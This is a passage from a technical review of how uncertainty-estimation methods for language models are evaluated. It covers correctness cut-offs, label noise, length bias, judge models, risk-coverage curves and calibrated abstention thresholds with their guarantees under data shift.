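Suppose the labels in the ten-answer example come from a similarity cut-off of 0.5. One wrong answer has a similarity of 0.45, and score A ranks it first while score B ranks it last. One correct answer has a similarity of 0.55, and A ranks it second while B ranks it ninth. All other similarities are below 0.4 or above 0.6.

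| Cut-off | Answers labelled correct | AUROC of score A | AUROC of score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Moving the cut-off by 0.1 changes only one label, but that change gives either method A or method B a large lead, depending on the direction of the move.

The example is extreme because it has only ten answers, but methods also change order on real data. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed answers to a conversational reading test, for which the original researchers had set the cut-off at 0.7. One score based on contradictions between sampled answers could rank at the top or bottom, depending on the cut-off. In a second test, GPT-4o mini compared answers to science questions with the correct option. Among six methods that use the model's internals, sequence probability came third at a cut-off of 0.5,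 fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9.

A plot of AUROC against the cut-off shows whether one method leads at every cut-off or only near the chosen one, which a single AUROC at ROUGE-L 0.5 can't show. The plot should also give the share of answers labelled correct at each cut-off, because near either end of the range one class has very few members and AUROC becomes erratic. Averaging AUROC over the whole range would be a poor substitute because it hides changes in the ranking and gives absurd cut-offs the same weight as sensible ones.

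Human labels help to identify sensible cut-offs, which differ between datasets. Santilli and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the kappa for ROUGE-L F1 fell from 0.41–0.47 at a cut-off of 0.1 to below 0.10 at a cut-off of 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, it rose from 0.10–0.13 to 0.38–0.48 between the same cut-offs.

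### Random label errors

A correctness function makes mistakes even without a cut-off. The effect of these mistakes is easy to calculate if they are random, meaning that they don't depend on the uncertainty score, either among answers that are really correct or among those that are really wrong.

Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are right, b the share of "wrong" labels that are right, and A the true AUROC. Take a random pair of one answer labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Both labels are right with probability ab, and the answer labelled correct then has the higher confidence with probability A. Both labels are mistaken with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which reverses the pair, so the probability is 1 − A. In the remaining cases the two answers are really both correct or both wrong, and either is equally likely to have the higher confidence. Adding these up gives

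measured AUROC = ab·A + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − A) + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Random errors therefore pull every method's measured value towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't favour any method. Santilli and colleagues, who derive the longer form, call the measured value noisy but unbiased in their main text, but their derivation shows it is biased towards 0.5.

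Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that each flip with probability p:

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

Their derivation assumes classes of equal size, so a and b both equal 1 − p and the two formulas agree. With unequal classes the loss is larger. The table shows the effect of flipping 10% of labels when the true AUROC is 0.80, and the last column shows how much of a true difference of 0.05 between two methods remains.

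| Model's accuracy | a | b | Measured AUROC | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.024 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.016 |

If a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy and the correctness function flips 10% of the labels, among correct and wrong answers alike, then 90 of the 900 correct answers are labeled "wrong", as are 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Half of the "wrong" labels are therefore false. The same happens whenever the flip rate equals the model's error rate, so a correctness function that was good enough for a weak model may be too crude for a strong one.

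Averaged over many tests, the order of methods stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. In a single test the order may change, because the differences between methods shrink while the sampling error stays roughly the same. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the correctness scores in a simulation and found that the ranking of methods became unstable as the noise grew.

If researchers estimate a and b from a hand-checked sample, they can reverse the calculation:

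A = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (a + b − 1)

At 90% accuracy with 10% flips, this division roughly doubles the sampling error along with the signal. It also works only for random errors.

### Answer length as a shared bias

The formula fails when the same property of an answer affects both its label and its uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues looked for such a property by testing four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). They compared eight uncertainty methods against seven correctness functions, and used some of these functions at several cut-offs. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, whereas reference answers in such datasets are often a name or a date.

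To compare the functions with human judgment, they had Qwen2.5 7B answer 450 questions, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD, and four annotators judged every answer. For each function, the table gives the range of kappa over the four sets of human labels and the rank correlation with answer length in the main experiments.

| Correctness function | Cut-off | Agreement with humans (kappa) | Correlation with length |
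|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
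| Judge model (Qwen2.5 72B) | None | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another human | None | 0.83–0.86 | Not measured |

ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and SentenceBERT with one of 0.9 both had a kappa of 0, which here means that they gave nearly every answer the same label. Earlier papers had used both cut-offs, but often with models that gave shorter answers, so their labels were not necessarily as bad.

Most correctness functions based on word overlap or embeddings gave longer answers lower marks. Sequence probability also falls with length (correlation −0.9). When a correct answer is long, ROUGE-L tends to label it incorrect and sequence probability tends to give it low confidence. The low confidence then counts as a success, which makes the measured AUROC too high. If confidence rose with length instead, the same labelling errors would make it too low.

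Santilli and colleagues included the number of tokens and the number of characters as uncertainty scores. These crude scores were competitive with the real methods when functions based on word overlap and embeddings labelled correctness, but ranked last when judges did. The three functions closest to the human labels (the prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) also gave more stable rankings of the methods.

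An uncertainty method trained on biased labels can learn their bias. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. When a probe was trained on ROUGE-L labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, but a probe trained on a judge's labels showed no such correlation. The first probe had apparently learned ROUGE-L's bias toward short answers.

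Length is the clearest case, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect, because they may raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference. Using the same language model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method is another risk, because its mistakes then affect both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores.

However, a correlation with length isn't always an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked every passage that the supplied documents didn't support. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained at least one such passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer responses have more room for an unsupported statement, and on this dataset and model the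 number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty methods.

To test what scores measure besides length, Agnimo and colleagues divided responses into fifths by length and compared responses within each fifth. The AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. The AUROC of sequence probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral 7B but was near or below chance for both Llama models. This check is more informative than removing every score that correlates with length, because it shows how much a method adds beyond length.

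### Choosing a favourable function

Because the correctness function affects the ranking, researchers could choose one that makes their own method look good. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness function and settings that most improved the rank of each of 14 methods on question-answering data. They counted how often each method then ranked in the top three, and compared this with its usual rank under an average of several judges.

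The share of tests in which the lowest token probability in the answer ranked among the top three methods rose from 12.5% to 50%. The share rose from 12.5% to 44% for length-normalised probability, from 37.5% to 69% for the probability of the model's single best answer, and from 12.5% to 33% for semantic entropy. Even answer length, used as an uncertainty score, rose from 31% to 56%. Only one of the 14 methods gained nothing.

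These figures show what deliberate selection could achieve, not that anyone did it. The baseline isn't ground truth either, because it also comes from judge models. Still, the gains are large enough to reverse many published comparisons, and a researcher could get part of them unintentionally by trying several correctness functions and keeping the one whose results seemed most sensible. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the function before looking at the scores, or by publishing the results for every function they tried.

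### Judge models and their errors

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models where possible, because these models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. They also advise checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

Their evidence is good for short factual answers but has two limits. The prompted judge and the model that wrote the annotated answers both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own or similar models' answers. This is a smaller worry here because AlignScore, which isn't related to Qwen, agreed with the annotators equally well. The annotators were also told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer matched the reference, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether the references are correct.

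Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year. Because these questions were selected for high disagreement, they can't be used to estimate the dataset's error rate, but they suggest that checking where judges disagree is an easy way to find bad questions.

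A judge can also label the same answer differently if the prompt, the model or just the random sampling changes. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many differences between methods.

To address this, they compute AUROC separately for each of several judges and average the results. The judges were models from three families, run with two prompts and different sampling temperatures. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40, so expense is a weak reason to rely on one judge for short answers.

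The halving is partly a result of the experiment's design. The experiment drew judges at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of 14 judgements per answer, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. This shows how much the judges in the pool differ, but it can't detect a mistake they all share, which averaging wouldn't remove.

Another option is to combine the judges' labels, for example by majority vote, and compute AUROC once. Suppose three judges each flip 10% of labels at random and independently, the classes are equal in size and the true AUROC is 0.80. Each judge's labels give an AUROC of 0.74, so the average of the three is also 0.74. A majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of answers and gives 0.78. Under these assumptions, voting gets closer to the true AUROC, while separate AUROCs show how much a conclusion depends on the judge. Real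 judges make many of the same mistakes, so voting helps less in practice. Liu and colleagues add that keeping only the answers on which judges agree could bias the sample, since the excluded answers may differ systematically from the rest.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared seven uncertainty methods using correctness labels from judges of differing quality. Judges with an F1 below 0.3 against trusted labels lowered the AUROC of the best methods, while the worst methods lost little or appeared to improve. The method that should have come last ranked between second and fourth. Random labeling errors would explain part of this, since they lower a high AUROC more than one near 0.5. With very poor labels, the ranking becomes nearly random, and the average rank in a random ordering of seven methods is fourth. If the worst method regularly rose to second place, that would suggest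 the judges' errors were related to the uncertainty scores.

For free-text answers, the best supported way to label correctness at present is to use a few judges from different model families and check them against a human-labelled sample. The sample should include answers of different lengths and from different models, so that researchers can check whether the judges' mistakes are related to answer length or to the model that produced the answer.

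### Tasks with known labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks that can be scored without judging the meaning of the output. They used BigCodeBench, where unit tests check whether a Python program works, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets constraints on its form.

COLLIE also served as a test of the judges, because the correct labels were known. Two texts can satisfy the same constraints but have entirely different meanings, so comparing an answer with a reference is misleading. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods at all similar to the one from the exact check. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and little on the sampling temperature. A judge that works well on trivia may therefore fail on another kind of task.

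Exact checks remove label noise only for tasks that have them. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different tasks favoured different uncertainty methods, so the best method for code may not be the best for questions about history. A faulty program can also pass its unit tests if they don't cover the fault.

Multiple-choice questions offer known labels on a wider range of subjects. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu and colleagues remove the options from the prompt and treat each one in turn as if the model had written it. Methods based on token probabilities can score an option directly. For methods based on agreement, the researchers sample answers from the model, add one option to the samples, and measure how well it agrees with them. Because the dataset includes the correct option for each question, the evaluation needs no reference matching, judge or cut-off.

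Liu and colleagues tested twelve confidence methods on four models and five datasets, covering common sense, medicine and reading comprehension. On the science questions mentioned above, the order of methods under multiple-choice labels was nearly the same as under GPT-4o mini's labels at a cut-off of 0.9, but it differed from the orders at 0.5 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues say they don't know which cut-off is the most reliable, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the multiple-choice order is right.

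The main drawback is that the model didn't write the options. Its own mistakes may be more fluent or more plausible to it than an examiner's wrong options, and a probe trained on the model's own answers may do badly on text from other sources. The approach also can't test question-level scores such as semantic entropy. Liu and colleagues therefore present it as an addition to the usual evaluation.

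### Correctness, adequacy and hallucination

Some disagreements about labels are really about what the score should predict. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) discusses the question "What is a date?", which a model can reasonably answer with a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. Semantic entropy is high if the model's samples include all three, although none of them is wrong.

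An evaluation with a single reference answer could hide this problem. If the reference is the fruit, an answer about the calendar is marked wrong, and the high semantic entropy appears to have predicted an error. The question's ambiguity would then bias both the correctness label and the uncertainty score, much as length does.

Ilia and Aziz proposed measuring confidence as the share of sampled answers that a classifier rates as adequate, and tested this score on datasets with several acceptable answers to each question. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Language models supplied both the adequacy ratings and most of the correctness labels, so shared mistakes could have raised the new score's AUROC. To check the labels, Ilia and Aziz annotated answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand and computed AUROC with both their own labels and GPT-3.5's.

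Agnimo and colleagues separate incorrectness from hallucination. They call a response an intrinsic hallucination if the information supplied with the question doesn't support it, and an extrinsic one if knowledge that the model should have from training doesn't support it. If a model summarizing a report adds a true fact that the report doesn't contain, the summary is factually correct but includes an intrinsic hallucination. If the model repeats an error from the report, the summary is faithful to the report but incorrect.

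The study tested 46 uncertainty methods with three models on four tasks, each of which measures something different. RAGTruth measures whether the supplied documents support the response, and PreciseWikiQA measures whether short answers are correct. LongWiki measures how many claims in a long answer are supported by Wikipedia, and NonExistentRefusal measures whether the model declines to describe something that doesn't exist. The table shows the average AUROC over the three models for two familiar uncertainty scores and for the number of tokens.

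| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy was useful on short factual questions but worse than chance at finding statements that the documents didn't support. To compare whole rankings of methods, Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks with the same model, but ranged from 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal to 0.71 on LongWiki across models on the same task.

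The choice of judge mattered much less in this study. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a Qwen model, the labels for PreciseWikiQA and NonExistentRefusal hardly changed. On LongWiki, the new judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers by quality similarly, so the comparison between methods stayed stable.

The difference between incorrectness and hallucination can't explain all of the low agreement between tasks, because the tasks also differ in answer length, subject and source of labels. A cleaner experiment would label the same responses twice, once for truth and once for support in the documents, and compare how the methods rank under each set of labels. Developers whose systems answer from supplied documents have good reason to test uncertainty methods on labels for support, since a high AUROC on trivia is a poor guide to how well a method will detect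 unsupported answers.

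## Selective prediction: error rate and coverage at a chosen threshold

A system that withholds its least confident answers needs a threshold to decide which ones. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With N questions and a threshold t,

coverage(t) = (answers with confidence ≥ t) / N

risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ t) / (answers with confidence ≥ t)

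Neither the error rate nor the coverage means much without the other. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter with a threshold of 0.85 released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were correct, so its error rate was 0%. On 500 questions from another dataset, it released only one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%.

### The risk-coverage curve

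We draw the curve for the ten-answer example by lowering the threshold to accept one more answer at a time and recording the risk at each step.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Errors under A | Risk under A | Errors under B | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
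| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 4 | 40% |

Score A's risk starts at 100% because its most confident answer is wrong. The next six answers are correct and bring the risk down to 14%, then the last three are wrong and raise it to 40%. Score B's risk starts at zero and rises unevenly to the same 40%, which is the model's error rate on all ten questions.

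Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. If at most 15% of the accepted answers may be wrong, a system can answer 70% of the questions using score A but only 30% using score B. If the limit is 10%, it can still answer 30% using B but none using A. At 50% coverage, the two scores give the same error rate. A stricter threshold can also increase the error rate, as it does with score A, where the three most confident answers have a higher error rate than the seven most confident.

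### Metrics at a working point

Risk at fixed coverage suits a system that must answer a fixed share of questions. If a support desk has enough staff to handle 20% of incoming questions, the model has to answer the other 80%, and its risk at that coverage is 25% with score A and 38% with score B. Accuracy after rejecting a fixed share of answers is one minus this risk, so rejecting 20% gives an accuracy of 75% with A and 62% with B.

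Coverage at fixed risk suits a service that must answer as many questions as possible within a limit on errors, such as a medical information service that allows at most 5% of its answers to be wrong. A developer who has no such limit but can assign penalties to errors and abstentions would do better with a utility-based metric.

A coverage target is much easier to meet than an error target, because setting the threshold requires only a sample of confidence values, not correctness labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds for a chosen abstention rate on half of a test set and measured the actual rate on the other half. The two rates differed by less than 1.2 percentage points on average for every model and dataset.

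*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used both kinds of metric to test self-verification, a version of P(True). It tested five small models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). Each model chose the option with the highest length-normalised probability, and its P(True) for that option was the confidence score. The baselines were the length-normalised probability and the plain sequence probability, each rescaled so that the options summed to 1. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B.

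| Benchmark | Confidence | AUROC | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Length-normalised probability | 0.555 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.666 | 0.463 |
| ARC-Challenge | Sequence probability | 0.753 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.679 | 0.334 |
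| TruthfulQA | Length-normalised probability | 0.593 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| TruthfulQA | Sequence probability | 0.742 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.351 | 0.118 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage at 10% risk from 0.009 to 0.463, or from about 10 of the 1,172 questions to more than 540. Much of that gain reflects a weak baseline, whose AUROC was barely above chance. The plain sequence probability, which needs no second prompt, reached a coverage of 0.334 at 10% risk and had a lower risk than self-verification at 80% coverage.

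On TruthfulQA, self-verification raised the AUROC by 0.07 over the length-normalised probability, but a system limited to a 10% error rate could still answer almost no questions, compared with 12% coverage using sequence probability. The ranking improved only among answers ranked too low to affect coverage at that limit. For two of the other models, TinyLlama and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, self-verification was worse than the length-normalised probability on this benchmark.

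The comparison with sequence probability isn't quite equal, because that baseline also selects its own answer to each question. It may have a lower risk partly because its answers are better. Phalod also read every working point off the test results, so the coverage of 0.463 at 10% risk assumes that a developer knows in advance which threshold to use.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

In practice, the developer chooses the threshold using a calibration set of labelled answers kept separate from the test data. The simplest rule is to take the most lenient threshold at which the error rate among accepted calibration answers is no higher than the target.

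The error rate in use can then exceed the target even if the new questions are of the same kind as the calibration questions. The accepted calibration answers are a finite sample, and the rule tends to select thresholds at which that sample happens to contain few errors. If the ten-answer example were the calibration set and the target were 15%, the rule would select a threshold of 0.60 for score A, where one of seven accepted answers is wrong. With one error in seven, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is 52%.

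Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured the size of these misses. Their target calibration error (TCE) sets a threshold for each of a range of target risks α and averages the gap between the target and the risk on the test set:

TCE = average over α of |R_test(α) − α|

They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at targets from 5% to 30%, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical exam questions). A judge model labelled the answers, and semantic entropy was computed from ten samples per question. For each model and dataset, they used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing thresholds and 15% for testing.

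Three of the scores were based on entropy or likelihood: length-normalised probability, semantic entropy, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. The fourth was a probe trained on correctness labels. Phillips and colleagues also combined the correctness probe with each of the other three scores. The table gives the TCE averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Length-normalised probability | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy and correctness probe |
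|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.189 | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | 44% | 0.278 | 0.109 | 0.189 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | 21% | 0.553 | 0.411 | 0.551 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Better ranking over all pairs, as measured by AUROC, did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC than the correctness probe (0.826 against 0.801) but missed its error targets by more. For Qwen3 4B on the same dataset, the combined score had the highest AUROC, 0.910, but its TCE was 0.077, compared with 0.045 for semantic entropy alone.

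Semantic entropy fails at low target error rates because it is zero whenever all ten samples agree, even on a wrong answer. If 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong, the lowest error rate a threshold can reach is 20%, since no threshold can separate tied answers. Phillips and colleagues call this a "risk floor". With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, none of the three entropy-based scores got below a 15% error rate at a useful coverage, and thresholds set for stricter targets missed them by a wide margin. Scores that included the correctness probe followed the targets more closely, because the probe gave different values to answers with the same entropy.

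Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding a correctness probe generally improves selective prediction. Their detailed results support this for the weaker scores. The probe lowered the TCE of the length-normalised probability in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered the TCE of semantic entropy in only 5 of 12, and the average got worse on both medical datasets. The evidence against relying on entropy alone at strict targets is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding a probe.

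TCE penalizes an error rate 5 points below the target as much as one 5 points above it, and it doesn't measure how many questions the system answers. If a threshold rejects everything, Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate, so a system that never answers gets the same TCE as one that always answers. This probably explains why six of the seven scores for Gemma on MedicalQA have an identical TCE of 0.657. The test sets were also small, at about 150 questions. If a system accepts 100 answers and its true risk is 10%, the observed risk has a standard error of 3 points, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in TCE mean little.

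### What a confidence bound guarantees

A developer can allow for sampling error by requiring an upper confidence bound on the risk, instead of the observed risk, to stay below the target. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compare two such bounds. Suppose k of n accepted calibration answers are wrong, and γ is the tolerated chance that the bound is too low. The Hoeffding bound is

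k/n + √( log(1/γ) / 2n )

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors among n answers would still have a probability of at least γ. It is exact for counts of errors and usually tighter than the Hoeffding bound. With 200 accepted answers, γ = 0.05 and a target error rate of 10%, the Clopper-Pearson bound allows up to 12 errors and the Hoeffding bound only 2. Even with no errors, Clopper-Pearson requires at least 29 accepted answers to certify an error rate of 10% at this γ, and 59 to certify 5%.

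These bounds hold for a single threshold that the developer fixed in advance. Searching through K thresholds creates K chances for a bound to fail, so Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses γ = δ/K for each, where δ is the tolerated failure rate of the whole procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure then either finds no threshold or finds one whose true risk is within the target. This guarantee holds for any score, however poor, if the calibration answers and later answers are exchangeable, which in effect means that they come from the same source.

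An alternative is to test thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) does this for models that mark objects in pictures. Dong and Shinnou say their experiments do this too, but their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, which their theorem does not cover.

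Their experiments used semantic entropy, seven models and 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves. At a target error rate of 5% on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding bound gave no valid threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper-Pearson bound gave one in every split for four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system answered 72% of the questions on average, and 4.2% of its answers were wrong. With Qwen2.5 3B, the Clopper-Pearson bound gave a threshold in 66 of the 100 splits, and in those the system answered only 24% of the questions.

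The guarantee counts a split without a threshold as a success, so it offers little assurance when thresholds are rarely found. For Vicuna 13B on multiple-choice commonsense questions, the Clopper-Pearson bound found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those splits was 5.5%. The calibration halves that passed probably had unusually low error by chance. A developer therefore has good reason to distrust a threshold from a procedure that usually fails to find one.

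Conformal prediction produces a set of answers and bounds how often the set contains no acceptable one. This does not limit the error rate among the individual answers a system accepts, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) do bound that error rate in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their method, which they call conformal risk control, selects the most lenient threshold whose Clopper-Pearson bound meets the target.

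Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC-Challenge with a target of 10% and δ of 5%. In 500 random splits, the test error exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of cases, depending on the model, about twice as often as δ seems to allow. A likely explanation is that the guarantee applies to the true error rate, whereas they counted a violation whenever the observed rate on the test half was above 10%. With about 500 accepted answers, the observed rate varies by more than a percentage point by chance, enough to produce violations in roughly 10% of splits. They instead attribute the violations to a loose bound from a small calibration set, but a loose bound would make violations rarer.

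A bound on the overall risk also allows some groups of users or questions to have a much higher risk than others. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions and tightened the confidence level so that all the bounds would hold at the same time. Qwen3 4B then had no violations in 500 splits, but its coverage fell from 85% to 48%. Its overall risk fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% target, so the method withheld many answers that the target would have permitted.

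Wrong correctness labels in the calibration set also affect the guarantee. Random errors mostly make it stricter, because most accepted answers are correct, so a flipped label usually turns a correct answer into an apparent error. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, coverage for Qwen3 4B dropped from 85% to 57%, and at 10% it dropped to 9%. A judge that tends to accept confident wrong answers would loosen the guarantee, and the problem would not be detectable from the bound.

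### Transfer to new data

The guarantees no longer hold when the questions change, and the risk can rise sharply even if the score works as well as before. Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, the accepted answers are wrong on 4% of all questions and correct on 64%, so the risk is 4/68, or about 6%. On harder questions, where the model is wrong half the time, the accepted answers are wrong on 10% of all questions and correct on 40%, so the risk is 10/50, or 20%.

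Salem and colleagues tested a milder change. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions in the test set to half. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3 4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. The overshoot was typically small, since Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, but the safety margin had disappeared. They defined difficulty by the same confidence score used to set the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, the error rate exceeded the target in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

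Changing the prompt can raise the risk more than changing the mix of questions. With a threshold set on the standard prompt, Qwen3 4B had a risk of 20.3%, twice the target, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A change to formal wording had almost no effect.

A threshold can also be too cautious on a new dataset. When Salem and colleagues applied thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, to ARC-Challenge, Llama answered 29% of the questions, compared with about 70% after calibration on ARC-Challenge itself. The other two models answered none. Calibrating only on a small number of labelled examples from the new dataset solved most of the problem. Llama's coverage was 0% with 25 examples, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Twenty-five examples could never have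 been enough, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is still above 10% after 25 answers without an error.

In the vision-language study, whether certified thresholds still met the risk target on a new dataset depended heavily on the model. On familiar data, the risk exceeded a 10% target in 2.1% of splits. On another image dataset, it exceeded an 8% target in 68% and 78% of splits for two models, but in only 2% for a third. For long answers, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds from one benchmark of factual writing kept the risk on another broadly near the target, though less closely than on the original benchmark.

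*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 scoring methods with thresholds set on 500 calibration questions. Each threshold was chosen to reach a target recall, the share of wrong answers that the system catches. The average recall error is the gap between the target and the achieved recall, averaged over targets from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, a similar set of factual questions (NaturalQA), or school mathematics (GSM8K).

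| Method | From TriviaQA | From NaturalQA | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) were equally accurate with thresholds from the same dataset, but P(True) missed by more than three times as much with thresholds from mathematics. Only three of the 19 methods, one of them semantic entropy, stayed below 0.10 in every test. The pattern was less regular with GPT-4o mini. For most methods, thresholds from NaturalQA worked better on TriviaQA than thresholds from TriviaQA did. This may be because the model makes more errors on NaturalQA, which makes the estimate of recall more precise.

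These tests are easier to pass than they look, because recall does not depend directly on how many answers are wrong. In the example above, the threshold caught 80% of errors on both sets of questions, so its recall error would have been zero even though the risk more than tripled. A method with a low recall error can still miss a target error rate badly when the model's accuracy changes.

### Models trained to abstain

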